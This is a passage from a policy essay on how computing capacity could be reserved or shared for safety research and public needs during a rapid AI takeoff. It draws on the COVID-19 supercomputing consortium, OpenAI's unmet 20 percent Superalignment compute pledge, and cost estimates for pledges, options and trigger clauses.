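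The members agreed to a short statement of intent instead of signing a contract with one another. Under it, each would provide computing time and expertise free of charge, at its own risk and without liability to the others. Researchers sent proposals to a single website, which ran on a system the National Science Foundation already used for nearly 2,000 requests a year. A panel of scientists judged each proposal's merit. A second panel, drawn from the members supplying the machines, then matched the approved projects to suitable computers. Researchers still had to sign the host's usual agreements, but this typically took only a day or two.

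By May 15, less than eight weeks after the launch, 50 projects were active, according to a timeline from NSF. The consortium eventually supported over 115 projects, on subjects from the structure of the virus to the delivery of medical supplies. By the end of 2021, the projects had produced more than 70 publications, datasets and other products.

The consortium's organisers call its direct effect on the pandemic "mixed". Research on patients, which could have helped soonest, was less successful than basic science. The organisers suggest this was because medical researchers had less experience with supercomputers, couldn't get enough patient data and had too few links to hospitals. Because its members had no formal agreements, the consortium could support only work that researchers would publish openly, which ruled out much of what drug companies might have done. A scheme for sharing compute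 during a takeoff could support academic safety research under the same rule, but not tests of an unreleased model or the defence of a power grid.

The chip company AMD gave compute without going through a central body. HPCwire (2020) reports that the company's COVID-19 fund had contributed 12 petaflops to more than 20 research organisations, about a fiftieth of the consortium's capacity.

The consortium is good evidence that willing owners can make their computers available quickly. It is weaker evidence that owners would do so in a takeoff, because its members gave up little. Many of the machines belonged to public laboratories and universities, whose job is to support research, and no company expected to lose its market to a rival that kept its own chips. The consortium was also set up with government involvement, though without legislation, as the White House took part from the first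 week.

### The National Strategic Computing Reserve

The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) proposed a permanent version of the consortium. It drew on the consortium's problems as well as its successes. Staff had been overworked, and other scientific projects had stalled while their machines were used for COVID-19 research.

It compares the reserve most closely to the US Merchant Marine, which keeps civilian ships and sailors ready for use in wartime. It also cites the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in which airlines promise aircraft for military emergencies and in return can compete for the Pentagon's peacetime business. The Pentagon has called up the air fleet three times, most recently for the evacuation from Afghanistan in 2021. For the computing reserve, a programme office would sign agreements with computer owners before a crisis, set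 the conditions for activation, and run at least one exercise a year. A separate federal body would approve each activation.

The council estimated that agencies would need about 20 percent more capacity than usual. The government would pay for the extra machines, and their hosts could use them for ordinary work between emergencies. In an emergency, the hosts would have to hand over a much larger share of the whole system. The office and its software would cost $4 million a year, so nearly all the expense would be hardware. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes supercomputers, advised the council not to let members opt out once their machines were needed in an emergency.

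The reserve has not progressed beyond a pilot office. The office's members include the Defense Department, the Department of Energy, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, according to NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research. The latest activities NITRD lists for the office are a report on a tabletop exercise in December 2024 and a workshop in March 2025. The office is the closest thing to a standing coordinator, but it was designed for disasters such as hurricanes and pandemics, and all its members are federal bodies.

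### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

OpenAI made the best-known private promise of compute. In July 2023 it announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the work over four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike led the team.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never got close to that share. Half a dozen unnamed sources told him that the team's compute came from OpenAI's ordinary budget, which managers revised every quarter, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra GPUs. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team, which had about 25 people left.

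Most of the sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. The team had lost the only person with enough influence to argue for its share. One source disagreed and said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

OpenAI told US senators that summer that it was still keeping the pledge, which it said had always covered safety work across the company. That is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, which introduced the team and promised the compute in the same passage. But the wording was vague, and according to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team whether it would get 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or almost nothing until the last year.

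Even on a generous reading, OpenAI's 20 percent pledge would have covered a shrinking share of its compute. The company had about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, so 20 percent was about 0.04 gigawatts, which was only 2 percent of the 1.9 gigawatts it had by 2025. (The original amount would be larger if "secured" included chips on order.) A pledge for a takeoff would have to be a share of the developer's compute at the time, because a fixed amount could become trivial within a year or two.

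The team also depended on the executives to keep their promise. It couldn't sue them, take its chips elsewhere or show outsiders how much compute it had received. OpenAI broke or at least badly stretched the pledge under ordinary commercial pressure, within a year and long before anything like a takeoff.

### Altman's share of compute for everyone

Altman has also suggested dividing compute among the whole population. On a 2024 podcast reported by TechSpot, he speculated about "universal basic compute", in which "everybody gets a slice of GPT-7's compute" and can use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. His February 2025 essay *Three Observations* mentions a "compute budget" for everyone on Earth as one of several strange-sounding ideas worth considering.

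Each person's slice of compute would be small at first. The 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 come to one for every 410 people, or about 21 chip-hours per person a year. That would be worth $59 at the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour. If a takeoff pushed the rent up to $8 an hour, the same share would be worth about $170. This rise in value with the rent is the main attraction over a fixed cash payment, because if most income goes to the owners of compute, as it does in Restrepo's model, everyone would own some.

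But people who needed money would sell their compute hours to whoever could pay most. Universal basic compute would therefore change who received the income from the chips much more than how the chips were used. It would do little for safety research or public services unless many people donated their shares.

Altman has since come to favour "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities". Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years* reports that he said in an interview on April 30, 2026 that he no longer believed in universal basic income as strongly as before. Weeks, who quotes his remark about collective ownership, objects that real redistribution takes public legislation and progressive taxes. An OpenAI policy paper similarly proposes a public wealth fund and a "Right to AI".

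These ideas don't bind OpenAI. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* points out that the company lobbied California's governor to veto SB 1047, a bill that would have created a public compute cluster. OpenAI may have objected to the bill's safety rules, or to any state regulation of AI, rather than to the cluster. Still, when a company talks about sharing compute but opposes laws that would require it, legislators have some reason to discount what it says.

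### What 5 percent would cost

Suppose the five hyperscalers released 5 percent of their chips. They owned 71 percent of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, so:

20,000,000 × 0.71 × 0.05 = 710,000 H100e

710,000 × 8,760 hours × $2.74 ≈ $17 billion a year

The table also prices a smaller reserve of 50,000 H100e, enough for testing, a good deal of safety research and perhaps some essential services.

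| Rent per H100e-hour | 710,000 for three months | 710,000 for a year | 50,000 for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.35 (one-year contract, March 2026) | $3.7 billion | $14.6 billion | $1.0 billion |
| $2.74 (completed rentals, October 2026) | $4.3 billion | $17.0 billion | $1.2 billion |
| $8 (possible takeoff price) | $12.4 billion | $49.8 billion | $3.5 billion |

A public body with 710,000 H100e would have about 40 percent of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and could finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in four weeks. Testing would need far less. The smaller reserve is 0.35 percent of the hyperscalers' chips, so an organiser might do better to ask for a small share on strict terms than for 5 percent on vague ones.

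The hyperscalers couldn't spread the loss evenly over their fleets, because they can't release chips they have leased to others, such as those Amazon has leased to Anthropic. If a company had leased out half its chips, giving up 5 percent of its fleet would take 10 percent of the chips it had left, including those that run its own search engine, advertising or AI laboratory. If the world's stock has since reached about 50 million H100e and the hyperscalers' share is unchanged, 5 percent of their fleets would now be about 1.8 million H100e.

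### Pledges, options and trigger clauses

A voluntary pledge is easy to make, but OpenAI's experience suggests it is unreliable. A better pledge would name who receives the compute, define their share and let an outside auditor check it every quarter, though it would still rely on the company's goodwill.

An option is a contract in which a buyer pays now for the right to rent chips later at a fixed price. Take an option on 50,000 H100e for a year at $2.74 an hour. If the rent rose to $8, the holder would save:

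($8 − $2.74) × 50,000 × 8,760 ≈ $2.3 billion

A buyer who saw a 10 percent chance of this would pay up to about $230 million for the option. The seller could rent out the reserved chips until somebody exercised it. Cloud companies already rent out machines at a discount to customers who agree to give them back at short notice, and Amazon gives customers of its "spot" service two minutes' warning.

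The seller would gain the same $2.3 billion by refusing to honour the option. The parties could guard against this by having the seller deposit a larger sum with a bank, which would go to the buyer if the seller didn't provide the chips. This would deter a seller interested mainly in money, but it might not deter a hyperscaler that thought the chips would determine whether its own laboratory won.

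A trigger clause would go into ordinary leases and sales contracts. It might require a developer to give up 2 percent of its leased capacity for six months, at a price set in advance, if a specified event occurred. Chip sellers can impose such conditions, and reserving 2 percent for emergencies would be a much smaller demand than Nvidia's reported limit on Chinese business. Like that limit, the clause would probably apply only to future contracts, so it would cover more of the world's chips each year as old contracts ended.

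The event is hard to choose. A rise in rental prices is easy to observe, but a fire at a memory factory could also cause one, and a developer might use chips it already had to accelerate its research without raising prices. A finding by independent evaluators that AI research had passed some speed would be closer to the real concern. But the evaluators would need access to the developer's unreleased models, and the developer would have reason to dispute the result because billions of dollars would be at stake.

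A public body could rent chips now, use them for ordinary science, and switch them to urgent work in a takeoff. This is the most dependable arrangement, but also the most expensive. The public body would already have its software, staff and data in place. The supplier could still cut off access, but it would have to do so openly, to a paying customer.

### Possible coordinators

| Coordinator | Leverage | Speed | Legitimacy | Antitrust risk |
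|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Strong over new chips, weak over those it has sold | Weeks to months | Low | High, because it dominates the GPU market |
| Cloud companies | Own most of the stock | Days, for chips they haven't leased out | Low | High if they act jointly, lower if each signs separately |
| Developers | Hold the models and long leases | Days | Low, since they would benefit from many of the choices | High if they jointly limit research |
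| A foundation | Money only | Months to sign contracts, then days | Moderate if donors don't control it | Low |
| A group of states | Money, law and export licences | Probably years to set up | Highest | Low |

If Nvidia ships around 55,000 H100e a day, it could contribute about 250,000 in three months by setting aside 5 percent. Somebody else would have to provide data centres for them, though, and a three-month takeoff might end before many were running. Cloud companies already have working chips, and developers have the models, so any scheme would need both groups.

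Antitrust law is a problem mainly for agreements between competitors. If five cloud companies agreed to keep 5 percent of their chips off the market, customers could accuse them of restricting supply to raise prices. The Defense Production Act can protect voluntary agreements of this kind, but only with the president's approval, and the scheme is supposed to work before the government acts. A foundation that signed a separate contract with each company would mostly avoid this problem.

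A large foundation could also afford the smaller reserve. The Gates Foundation plans to spend about $9 billion in 2026, so a few big donors together could pay $1.2 billion a year, but not $17 billion. The foundation could work with the National AI Research Resource rather than build everything from scratch. The resource's new operator, the San Diego Supercomputer Center, took part in the COVID-19 consortium.

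### Who would decide what counts as public use?

During the pandemic nearly everyone agreed on the goal, so scientists could choose projects on merit. In a takeoff, a safety laboratory, an army and a hospital network might all ask for the same 50,000 chips, and no panel of experts could choose between them on technical grounds. Hazell accepts that it would be hard to specify in advance what counts as defensive. IFP argues that only democratically accountable leaders have "the legitimacy and power" to coordinate such a shift of resources. Governments haven't settled how to allocate their own machines either. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that most public compute schemes mainly serve researchers, not wider public needs.

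The objection is very strong against a private body that would control 5 percent of the hyperscalers' chips indefinitely. It is weaker against a small reserve that could be used only for a few purposes, such as testing new models and protecting hospitals and power grids, if the reserve published every decision and passed to public control as soon as a legislature voted to take it over. Even then, somebody would have to decide whose power grids to protect first. The hyperscalers are all American, and other countries might reasonably doubt that an American foundation would treat them equally.

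### Would governments really be slower?

During the pandemic, the US government moved about as fast as the consortium. The consortium's first project started on March 26, 2020, and President Trump signed a $2.2 trillion relief law the next day. Officials can also use powers they already have, as they did with the November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese companies, which took effect the day it was published. If a takeoff looked like an emergency, the US government might place priority-rated orders with cloud companies before a private coordinator had finished vetting its first applicants.

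Governments acted quickly in 2020 because the emergency was obvious. A takeoff might first appear as a few months of unusually good results inside one or two companies, and officials could spend much of that time arguing about whether anything had changed. Allocating compute would also compete with other urgent matters for their attention. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, argues that AI able to speed up research could force consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession, on subjects from new weapons to AI-enabled autocracy.

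Contracts signed beforehand would still be useful if the government moved first. It could take over an agreement with a fixed price, a tested connection and engineers who had practised using it, instead of spending the first weeks negotiating its own. The main danger is that legislators might treat a small private reserve as a reason to put off creating a public one.
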